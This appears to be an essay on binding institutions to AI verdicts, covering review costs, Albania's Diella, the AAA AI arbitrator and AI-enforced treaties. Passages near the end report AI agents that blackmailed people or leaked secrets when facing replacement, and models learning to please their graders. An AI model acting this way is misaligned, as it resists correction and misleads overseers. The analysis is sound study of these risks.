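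Finally, people need to keep the skill that an override requires. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to detect growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share in which they found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. There is less evidence that practice prevents this loss. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their physical control of the aircraft had held up fairly well despite little practice, but they had more trouble working out where they were and noticing failed instruments. An agency that wants its staff to keep their judgement should probably have them decide some cases from the original file, instead of only rehearsing the override procedure.

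### What it costs to check

Having people check every verdict from a large automated system is expensive. Suppose an agency issues 10,000 automated verdicts a week and a person needs 15 minutes to check one properly. Checking them all would take 2,500 hours a week, or about 71 reviewers working 35 hours each on nothing else. At $40 an hour, that would cost $100,000 a week.

If 2% of the verdicts are wrong, perfect reviewers would correct 200 errors. Reviewers as passive as the one in the earlier example, who caught a tenth of the errors, would correct 20 for the same money. An agency that employs seven reviewers for this workload gives them about 90 seconds per verdict and should not describe the result as human review.

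If the agency instead checks a random 5%, fewer than four reviewers can cover the 500 verdicts in a total of 125 hours, for $5,000. The sample would contain about 10 of the 200 errors, so about 190 people would receive a wrong verdict that nobody had checked. Each error found still costs $500, so sampling doesn't make it cheaper to correct individual cases, but it lets the agency estimate how often the system is wrong. One week's sample would usually put the error rate between 1% and 3%, and a rise to 10% would be obvious immediately.

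A random sample can still miss a fault that affects few people. If the software wrongly refuses all 20 applicants a week who have an unusual kind of income, there is a 36% chance that the sample includes none of them. Even if it includes one or two, a reviewer may mistake them for isolated errors. Appeals can reveal such a fault, because the people affected know their own circumstances. If 200 people a week contest their verdict and each case takes an hour, the appeals and the sample together need between nine and ten reviewers.

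The agency can also use the sample to trigger a halt. Suppose it stops issuing verdicts whenever reviewers find more than 25 errors among the 500. This rule would almost never halt a system with a true error rate of 2%, but it would almost certainly halt one with a rate of 10% in the first week. The reversal rate for Michigan's computer-only fraud findings was far higher than 10%. No welfare agency in the cases above had such a rule.

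Financial markets have more experience with automatic halts, and the results are mixed. The five-second pause during the 2010 flash crash seems to have helped. In January 2016 China's exchanges introduced a rule that closed the stock market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in four days, possibly because traders rushed to sell before prices reached the limit, and regulators suspended the rule. Benefit claimants cannot start a rush like that, but officials could undermine a halt more quietly by classifying errors as matters of opinion. The people who count the errors should not work for the manager whose system the halt would stop.

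## What changes when the verdict comes from an AI model?

An official has fewer good reasons to overrule an AI model than to overrule a fixed formula, because the model can take more of the facts into account. But she will find the model's mistakes harder to recognise. A caseworker who has a claimant's payslips can see that an averaged income is wrong, but she may not see what is wrong with a fluent ten-page decision that cites the evidence. Institutions have so far delegated less to AI models than some announcements suggest. Two of the most publicised examples, a "minister" in Albania and an arbitrator in the United States, do not yet decide anything alone.

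### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced an AI-generated minister called Diella. He promised that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders and make the tenders "100-percent corruption-free", according to Dawn's *Albania names AI generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025). Until then Diella had been a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services.

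The president's decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role, and *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) found that it was still a chatbot in February 2026.

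Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament nevertheless challenged the appointment, but a majority of the Constitutional Court rejected their petition on 8 October 2026. The decision, printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), states that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. The petition failed partly because Diella has no such powers and does not hold a constitutional office, so the court could not review its appointment as it would a minister's.

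Rama's plans have also become more modest. In November 2026 he announced that work was about to begin on a new procurement system, in which Diella would gather each bidder's records from more than 40 public registers. It would also supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. But the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of the announcement, states that humans will continue to make the decisions.

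Diella currently issues no verdicts on tenders, so it is not on the scale of binding. The planned system would start at its first step, as advice. Even advice could determine who wins a tender if it shapes the specification, because a specification that only one company can meet fixes the result before any official compares the bids.

### An arbitrator that writes the first draft

Arbitration is a private alternative to a lawsuit, in which both sides agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers such cases, launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone, and both parties must agree to use it. Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025) reports that the AAA trained it on about 1,400 past cases.

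The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the process:

1. The parties submit their arguments and evidence. The model summarises them, and the parties correct any mistakes in the summaries.
2. The model identifies the key issues. A human arbitrator edits its summaries of those issues and comments on its analysis.
3. The model drafts an award.
4. The arbitrator revises the draft as she sees fit, then signs and issues the award.

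The American Arbitration Association insists that a human decides every case, but its rules have both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which the human reviews, validates and finalises. The parties never see the model's analysis of the key issues or its draft award.

The draft is formally advice, since it has no effect until the arbitrator signs it. In practice it may work more like a default, because signing it takes less effort than rewriting it. An arbitrator who has signed dozens of good drafts is also at risk of the approval fatigue found among people who supervise coding agents.

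An award becomes much more binding once the arbitrator signs it. American courts can overturn it only on narrow grounds such as bias or misconduct, and they generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning, as the law professor David Horton explains in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). The arbitrator's review may therefore be the only real chance to correct the model's mistake. But if she were removed from the process and no human signed off on the award, another law professor, Amy Schmitz, doubts that courts would enforce it.

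The AI arbitrator had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). In October 2025, before the launch, the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* cited early tests in which cases finished 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. The AAA later told Bloomberg Government that a case could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40% to 50%, but neither estimate addresses whether the awards are right.

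### Facts that a formula leaves out

The broken-leg problem arises because a formula uses only the facts its designers included, whereas an AI model can use whatever facts someone puts in the file. Robodebt's software could only average a yearly income, but a model that read an employer's letter could have worked out that a woman had lost her job halfway through the year. English law forbids officials to refuse to listen to an applicant with something new to say, and a model can at least process every applicant's submission in full.

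This weakens one of the best arguments for a human override, but only for facts in the case file. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County caught faulty scores because they could listen to the call and look up the original records. An arbitrator in a documents-only case has no witnesses to question and reads the same papers as the model. The AAA began with these cases because they are fairly standardised and the parties want them settled cheaply. They are probably also where a human reviewer can add the least. The parties may catch more errors by checking the summaries than the arbitrator does in her review, because they know what happened on the building site.

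### Reasons that persuade the reviewer

A formula produces only a number, but an AI model also produces reasons for its verdict, and it is hard to tell good reasons from ones that only sound good. The dermatologists who used CORA often gave up a right answer when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong one.

A Canadian arbitrator made a similar mistake in 2025. He dismissed a clinic's C$1,225,000 claim because the clinic had missed a deadline, and every legal authority in his award was fictitious. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026, in the first publicly reported case of its kind. The arbitrator said he had written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and trusted the results without checking them. The court still found that he had improperly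 delegated his decision. It allowed arbitrators to use AI for assistance, as they might use a law clerk, as long as the AI does not drive the decision.

The invented citations made this case easy to prove. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI when there are no such obvious errors. As models invent fewer citations, an arbitrator who signs a draft unread will leave less evidence. Courts will then find it harder to enforce a rule against delegation, even if arbitrators are delegating more.

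Familiarity may make reviewers less careful. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who do not. They may have learned that it is reliable, stopped looking for its errors, or started using it because they already trusted it.

One remedy would be to have the model draft an award for each side, so that the arbitrator must choose between two sets of reasons. Another would be to show the draft to the parties. The side about to lose has the strongest incentive to find a mistake, but under the AAA's process it sees the reasons only once the award is final. Letting the parties comment would add a round of argument and reduce the savings.

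### A commitment to what, exactly?

A fixed formula gives the same answer to the same inputs until somebody edits it, but a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and its supplier may replace it with a new version. A promise to obey "the AI" is therefore incomplete unless the institution also specifies the version, the instructions, the documents and which run counts.

Without that last detail, an official who is supposedly bound by the verdict can still secretly override it. Suppose a model favours a certain company in 30% of runs. An official who secretly runs it five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one verdict for that company, which he can present as the model's decision.

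The version of the AAA's rules in force when someone files a case governs that case. An institution could likewise keep the same model version throughout a case, although a long case would then end with an outdated model. If the institution replaces the model instead, staff who have learned where the old version goes wrong must start again with the new one.

The parties can also study the model. The AAA offers a Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI arbitrator's analysis to predict an outcome from one side's submission. The prediction is not binding, and it could help people settle a weak case before spending money on it. But if a party can run the simulator many times, it can keep rewording its argument until the predicted result improves, which it could not do with a human arbitrator. Some of the rewording would make the argument clearer, but some might exploit quirks of the model unrelated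 to the merits.

### Declining to give a verdict

A model that decides cases needs to be able to refer a case to a person when it lacks a sound basis for a verdict. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures a similar ability by counting how often a model guesses when it does not have the right answer. In October and November 2026, it found that leading models guessed on 4% to 59% of the questions they could not answer correctly.

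Suppose a tribunal sends 1,000 cases to a model that cannot decide 100 of them correctly. If the model guesses at the highest of these rates, 59 people receive a wrong verdict and 41 cases go to a human. At the lowest rate, four people receive a wrong verdict. The test uses factual questions, so these rates may not hold for legal judgements. A low rate is not enough by itself, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

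The tribunal must also decide what happens when the model declines to give a verdict. In Michigan, MiDAS treated a claimant's silence as fraud, and in the Aston Villa match, officials took the lack of a signal to mean there was no goal. If a model fails to decide, the case should go to someone with time to examine it, and the failure should never count against either party.

### Panels of models, and models that please the grader

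An institution might try to replace human review with a panel of models. If three models are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong in only 2.8%. If they always make the same errors, the panel will be wrong in 10% of cases, the same as a single model.

Sumer Vaid (November 2026) found that cheating spreads among AI agents, which is a reason to doubt that a panel of AI models would be independent. An institution can prevent models from influencing each other this way by hiding each model's answer from the others until all have finished. It would still need models from different makers, and even those might share errors if they learned from similar data.

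Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) found that training can also teach models to please their grader. An AI judge trained on reviewers' approval could similarly learn to produce awards that arbitrators will sign, whether or not the awards are correct. That would make a low override rate even harder to interpret. In Geraats's model, a central banker avoids being overruled by giving the government just enough of what it wants. A fixed formula cannot do this, but an AI model that has learned what its reviewers accept might do something similar, even if nobody intended it.

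### When the reviewer is the weaker judge

A reviewer who is less accurate than the model cannot find its errors just by deciding each case again. Suppose the model is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases, an arbitrator reviewing its verdicts is right in 80%, and their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree in 23 of every 100 cases, and the model will be right in 19 of those and the arbitrator in four. If she overrides the model whenever they disagree, accuracy falls from 95% to 80%.

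If two such arbitrators independently disagree with the model, the model is still right 54% of the time. If three do, the arbitrators are right 77% of the time. Real arbitrators read the same papers and had similar training, so their errors overlap and each extra opinion would add less than it does here.

The institution has the same trouble when it tries to judge her overrides afterwards. A tennis replay shows where the ball landed, but a contract dispute may have no later event that settles who was right. If the only available test is another person's opinion, the institution can end up punishing her for the four good overrides and the 19 bad ones alike, or letting them all stand.

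People can still check some things without being better judges than the model. Mayer Brown notes that looking up a legal citation takes only minutes. An arbitrator can also confirm a sum or notice that the draft does not address an exhibit. An override based on such a defect is much easier to defend than one based on a different overall impression, and an institution can test whether the override was justified.

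### A halt within 35 seconds

Some developers build in an override. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But somebody has to give that order first. If a fault goes unnoticed for three days and managers then discuss it for two hours, the halt system accounts for about 0.01% of the delay. A company could have other models watch for faults around the clock, which should help people notice some problems sooner. But the safeguard would then depend partly on models, and a problem they missed would not prompt anyone to order a halt.

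Someone also has to be willing to halt a valuable system before being sure it has failed. Australia could have switched off income averaging without technical difficulty, but it kept using the method for almost three years after heavy public criticism because stopping meant giving up promised savings. An official who halts a system by mistake is easy to blame, while the harm from waiting may never be traced to anyone. Setting a threshold in advance helps by making the halt routine, and protection from reprisal helps when nobody foresaw the danger.

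Institutions that issue verdicts need a fallback as well. A company can leave a training job idle for a week or two, but a benefits agency cannot leave people without money for that long. If the agency has dismissed the staff who used to decide claims, its managers will hesitate to halt even a system they know is faulty.

### The case for binding people to AI verdicts

Many past commitments did harm because a formula could not take an honest explanation into account. An AI model can, so forbidding officials to overrule it need not mean ignoring everyone whose circumstances are unusual. If the model is more accurate than the officials, and they have no information that it lacks, their overrides will do more harm than good. In that case, reviewing its verdicts costs money and misleads the public into thinking that somebody is catching the errors.

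Binding can also make corruption less profitable. An official who can overrule a model's choice in a public tender is worth bribing, and an honest company that expects the official to take the bribe may not bother to bid. This is one of the few problems that a good default can't solve, because even if officials override the model in only one tender in 100, it may be the one worth the most. Taking away the power to override could lead companies to submit better bids, just as a credible law against building on a flood plain changes where people build.

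### The case against

People with money at stake will try to make the model less accurate, but the argument for binding assumes that its accuracy is fixed. Suppose a model makes ten random mistakes in 1,000 tenders. On average, they affect 1% of the money. Now suppose its only mistakes come from one bidder, who has found wording that reliably wins and uses it on the five largest contracts. The error rate is half as high, but if those contracts make up 40% of spending, the mistakes affect 40 times as much money. A test on ordinary tenders would not have predicted this, and officials who could not override the verdicts could not correct the mistakes.

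Taking discretion away from procurement officials gives more of it to the people who run the model, who still have to choose the version, write its instructions and maintain the registers it reads. Shehu reports that in December 2025 an Albanian court placed senior officials of the agency that runs Diella under house arrest in an investigation into alleged corruption, reportedly involving the agency's own tenders. The allegations are unproven. But a bribe to someone who can alter the model's instructions could affect every tender in the country, rather than only those one official handles.

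The model's mistakes are also harder to recover from than an official's. They can occur in every case at once, a second model may repeat them, and the people who might have noticed them lose their skill as they stop deciding cases. If AI enforced treaties that nobody could revoke, as some have proposed, the parties also could not repeal the arrangement after discovering a fault.

These objections apply much more strongly to giving up the power to halt or repeal than to restricting case-by-case overrides. If the parties to a small dispute have consented, it could be reasonable to let the arbitrator depart from the model only when she can identify a defect that others can check. The AAA would first have to measure how often the drafts are right, using cases in which independent experts agree on the answer. Public tenders affect people who never consented, and bidders have far more to gain from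 manipulating the model. In tenders, officials could lose the power to choose a different winner but keep the power to suspend an award and send it to a body outside the agency that runs the model.

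## Should AI enforce agreements that nobody can revoke?

AI should probably not enforce an agreement that its parties could not end by mutual consent. Rivals mostly need protection from a partner who leaves suddenly and alone, and an agreement can provide that while still letting the parties change it together. A government that let a model choose its contractors could still repeal the arrangement, but some researchers have imagined AI systems that would hold states to their promises permanently. Nobody has built such a system, so the case for and against it rests mostly on argument rather than evidence.

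### Why rivals fail to make deals they both want

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative essay on AI and competition between great powers, explains one reason countries fail to reach such a settlement. A country that disarms in return for a promise has no protection if its neighbour breaks that promise. The problem is worse when power is shifting, because a rising country cannot bind itself to keep its promises once it is stronger, and its rival may prefer to fight while it still can. Hammond and colleagues mention a hypothesis that the First World War began partly this way, because Germany feared Russia's growth and Russia could not credibly promise restraint.

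AI could shift power faster than any earlier technology. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney thinks that if only one country developed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), it would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over all the others. Nobody could then make it honour its earlier treaties. Companies have a similar difficulty. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would favour slower development, but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible.

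A small example, adapted from a model in Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), shows the problem and how an enforcer could solve it. Suppose two countries agree to limit AI development, and keeping the deal is worth 10 to each. Winning a race would be worth 20, and losing it would be worth 0. Any race also has a 20% chance of catastrophe, which would be worth 0 to both. If both countries race from the start, each has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.5 × 20 = 8. If one country secretly breaks the deal first, its chance of winning if there is no catastrophe rises to 80%, so its expected payoff is 12.8 and its rival's is 3.2.

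| | B keeps the deal | B breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3.2, B gets 12.8 |
| A breaks the deal | A gets 12.8, B gets 3.2 | A gets 8, B gets 8 |

A and B each gain by breaking the deal, whatever the other does, so each ends up with 8 when both could have had 10.

If an enforcer penalises whoever breaks the deal, a country does not gain by cheating an honest partner when the expected penalty is more than 2.8. Above 4.8, it does better by keeping the deal even when its partner cheats. An enforcer that catches only half of all breaches must double its penalties to reach these thresholds.

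An enforcer that only raised the alarm might also be enough to deter cheating. If a quick response by the rival cut the cheat's chance of winning from 80% to 60%, cheating would be worth 9.6, which is less than the 10 from keeping the deal. But the deal would be fragile, because a country that expected its partner to cheat would still get more from racing (8) than from waiting (6.4).

Aarne and Petrie's figures are more favourable to agreement. If winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the deal, and a race has at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, the deal holds unless the first country to break it has about a 74% chance of winning. They acknowledge that defeat by a rival is no better than catastrophe in their model. Most governments would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed, which makes cheating more tempting than the model implies.

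### What an AI enforcer would need

The proposals give AI very different amounts of power. In *Freeing Thucydides*, rival states would give AI systems control of weapons and have the systems enforce a negotiated settlement indefinitely. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers promises between AI systems that cannot read each other's intentions. The systems could jointly build a much more capable arbitrator that would judge whether a promise was sincere but have no power to punish. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that each state's AI agents obey orders unless the orders would violate a chosen treaty. Aarne and Petrie want to put the rules into AI chips, which could prove what they had computed or block forbidden computations.

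All of these require verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the Cuban missile crisis as a sign that a grave threat can push even rivals to cooperate quickly, but warns that states might cooperate only if they can check each other's compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. Looking at the numbers inside a model does not reveal how it will behave, and any device that checks compliance needs checking too. But *Freeing Thucydides* argues that the parties need only enough confidence to prefer the deal to the alternative, not certainty.

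How confident they can be depends on how large a violation must be to matter. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in 1,000 finished chips, chosen at random. That would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, but less than a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. Secretly training a forbidden model would take a great many chips, while stealing a finished model might take only one.

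The enforcer must also resist tampering. Two blocs that distrust each other could each make a processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. But automatic enforcement has a weakness that a system that only raises an alarm does not. A country that found a flaw could free its own chips from the rules while its rival's chips remained bound by them, and then refuse to approve a repair. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable than one that enforces its rules automatically. They allow an exception if breaking the rules for even a few hours could bring a decisive advantage, which they do not find plausible at present.

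The parties must agree on what the terms mean. A chip can measure how much computation a training run uses, but the harm often depends on how somebody uses the result. An AI judge could consider a treaty's purpose as well as its wording, and *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that it could apply the ordinary international rules of interpretation or special rules backed by a tribunal. That would help with loopholes but would not settle a sincere disagreement about whether, say, destroying a neighbour's missile base counts as defence. The more freedom the judge has to interpret, the more the parties depend on reasoning they may be unable to check.

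Finally, somebody must control the physical means of enforcement. A penalty is useless if it arrives after the cheat has won, so the enforcer must act early or be stronger than any party. An enforcer that controls chips has some leverage, because no country can yet make the most advanced ones alone. An enforcer that controls weapons has more leverage, but the parties have no way to stop it if it goes wrong. *Freeing Thucydides* accepts that its proposal leads to a single AI power that "does not die and faces no external rivals".

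### How long could such an arrangement last?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Their argument has three steps:

1. An institution could preserve its goals exactly. It could store a digital mind that understands them well enough to judge new situations, keep copies in many places, and use error correction to repair any damage.
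2. It could keep its staff loyal, because AI systems would do all the essential work. Whenever it doubted their judgement, it could start up a fresh copy of the original mind, which would have had no chance to change its views. It could also brief several copies in different ways and take a majority vote.
3. It could survive its enemies if the world's main powers had given it overwhelming military and economic strength. It would need to watch people closely enough to stop them from building very destructive weapons or a rival institution.

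Finnveden and colleagues are confident in the first and last steps but less certain of the middle one, partly because nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. They argue that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build it.

The danger is lock-in, a state in which nobody can change an arrangement without unacceptable losses. Error correction would preserve any mistake in the institution's goals along with the rest. Finnveden and colleagues note that some stability may be necessary to stop a worse regime from making itself permanent. They suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting.

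A society might also reach lock-in without deciding to. The institution could begin with enough stability to last a few decades, then invest in becoming more stable over time. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts a similar but much faster process, in which small agreements grow into comprehensive and permanent ones. Starting with a modest agreement is therefore a weak safeguard unless its terms limit what it can become.

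### What anyone has tested

No state has put an AI system in charge of a treaty, and nobody could test a claim about millions of years. The payoff models show only what follows from their assumptions. Hammond and colleagues note that a related idea, in which programs establish trust by reading each other's code, works in theory but has found no practical use. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists verifying claims about AI systems among the open technical problems.

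Some evidence suggests that AI agents might not keep to the terms. *Treaty-Following AI* cites tests in which leading agents, when facing replacement or a conflict with their assigned goal, blackmailed people or leaked secrets, often despite direct orders not to. It also cites experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. None of these AI agents were designed to follow a treaty, so the results show why a state's rivals might want its agents to be designed that way, but not whether such a design would work.

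The best real-world evidence comes from treaties that people enforced or failed to enforce. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental agreements and found none that specified conditions under which the whole agreement would end. Their exit terms mainly cover a state that wants to leave early. Making a treaty permanent has not guaranteed compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date and no state has used its right to withdraw, yet Boris Yeltsin, as Russia's president, admitted a violation.

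### Objections to making it irrevocable

The original terms may be wrong, as investors in The DAO discovered. A likely AI treaty would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Finke points out that such a limit does not stop progress, because better algorithms and data allow developers to do more with the same computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after five years a limit that nobody could change would permit models that would have needed 32 times as much computation when the treaty began. Defenders can reply that an AI enforcer could apply the purpose of the limit instead of the number, but the parties would then be bound by whatever the enforcer decides that purpose is.

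Even good terms can meet circumstances that nobody foresaw. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 15-year START nuclear treaty, but the Soviet Union collapsed before it expired. International law allows a state to leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, their consent depended on the old circumstances, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. An AI judge could apply this test, perhaps more impartially than a government that wants to leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, citing American hostility, and other states still dispute whether it was entitled to withdraw. Ruling on such claims might be a better use of AI than making withdrawal impossible.

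A few people might also bind everyone else to a permanent agreement. *Freeing Thucydides* concedes that a settlement would favour whoever held power when it was made, and that leaders whose AI systems were loyal to them personally could seize everyone else's wealth and make the result permanent. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that treaties have more legitimacy than rules written by a private company because states consent to them. This is a fair defence of an ordinary treaty, but it is weaker for a permanent one, because most of the people it governed would be born too late to object.

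The problem of binding threats is harder to dismiss, because a device that makes promises credible can also make extortion credible. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which would earn more if the hacker could guarantee to restore the victim's files after payment. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* offers a partial answer, which is that a complicated promise needs the other side's help to verify, and the target of a threat has little reason to help. Likewise, a kidnapper cannot get a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. A jointly built arbitrator could refuse to certify threats. The post admits that simple automatic devices are an exception, since a victim can understand them without cooperating. A state that wanted to threaten its neighbours would therefore ignore the arbitrator and build something more like Perimeter.

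If commitments work, everyone also wants to make them first. Suppose two countries are dividing resources worth 100 and would normally take half each. If only one commits to taking 70, it gets 70, because its rival would rather accept 30 than fight. If both commit, they fight and get nothing. When neither can see whether the other has committed, in one equilibrium each commits 40% of the time. They then fight 16% of the time and get 42 each on average, which is less than the 50 each would get if neither could commit.

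One remedy is a conditional commitment, such as a promise to demand only half if the other side does the same. A shared enforcer could also refuse to register incompatible demands. But both remedies require the rivals to cooperate before either has committed, and a country that thinks it is ahead may commit without waiting.

Hammond and colleagues warn about inflexible commitments in general. A commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, so states that want credibility have a reason to remove people from the process. In a network of such commitments, one mistaken trigger could set off others. For example, if an enforcer wrongly penalised one country, an ally's system might be committed to retaliate, and a third country's system to respond to that retaliation. Hammond and colleagues recommend research on commitments that the parties can renegotiate fairly when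 circumstances change. However, being able to renegotiate a commitment also weakens it, as it would have for Schelling's house buyer.

### Commitments that the parties can still change

An agreement can give up some of its binding force in exchange for a way to correct mistakes. Four designs do this, and each loses something different:

| Design | Problem it addresses | Benefit of commitment it gives up |
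|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Terms that become outdated | Assurance about what happens afterwards |
| Amendment by joint consent | Mistakes that every party wants to fix | Protection for outsiders if the parties change the terms at their expense |
| Several independent judges | One faulty or corrupted judge | Speed, and some certainty that a breach will bring a penalty |
| Reversible penalties | Punishing an innocent party | The deterrent effect of the harshest penalties |

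Finke recommends an AI agreement that lasts five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. But developers who expected it to end could use the last months to prepare for a race. Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. That would give the other states roughly the time they needed to respond to a newcomer, but only if construction does not get faster.

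Letting the parties amend an agreement by joint consent gives up the least human control. International law already allows the parties to a treaty to end it at any time if they all agree. This rule is enough for both countries in the payoff example, because each fears only that the other will withdraw on its own. A stricter rule could still be useful if the parties might collude, for example to lift a ban on a weapon that they would use against others.

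The practical difficulty is that each party has a veto. In Aarne and Petrie's design, AI chips accept new rules only when every major bloc has signed them, and each set of rules expires after a period such as three months so that nobody can keep using an old version. If the blocs failed to agree on new rules in time, all the chips would lock, so any bloc could demand concessions in return for its signature. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the current rules. They also suggest giving the chips a permanent set of basic rules to fall back on, which would always allow small computations, though this would be hard to build.

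Adding judges helps only if the voting rule is right. Suppose each of three judges detects 80% of real breaches, wrongly accuses an innocent party in 5% of cases, and errs independently. If all three must agree before a penalty applies, false accusations almost disappear, but the panel catches only 51% of breaches. A majority rule catches 90% and wrongly accuses fewer than 1% of innocent parties. These figures no longer hold if the judges are partisan. If two rival blocs each supply a judge that always takes their side, the third judge decides every case alone.

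Reversible penalties work best when the parties put something at stake in advance. In the payoff example, an enforcer that caught half of all breaches could deter a country from cheating an honest partner by holding a deposit worth 6, and could return it if a finding of breach proved wrong. A deposit would not deter a country that valued victory far more highly, and against such a country the speed of a penalty matters more than its severity. An enforcer could suspend the country's access to advanced chips within hours of a suspected breach, then give human judges a few weeks to confirm or lift the suspension. An innocent country would lose those weeks of work rather than a war, and it could claim compensation.
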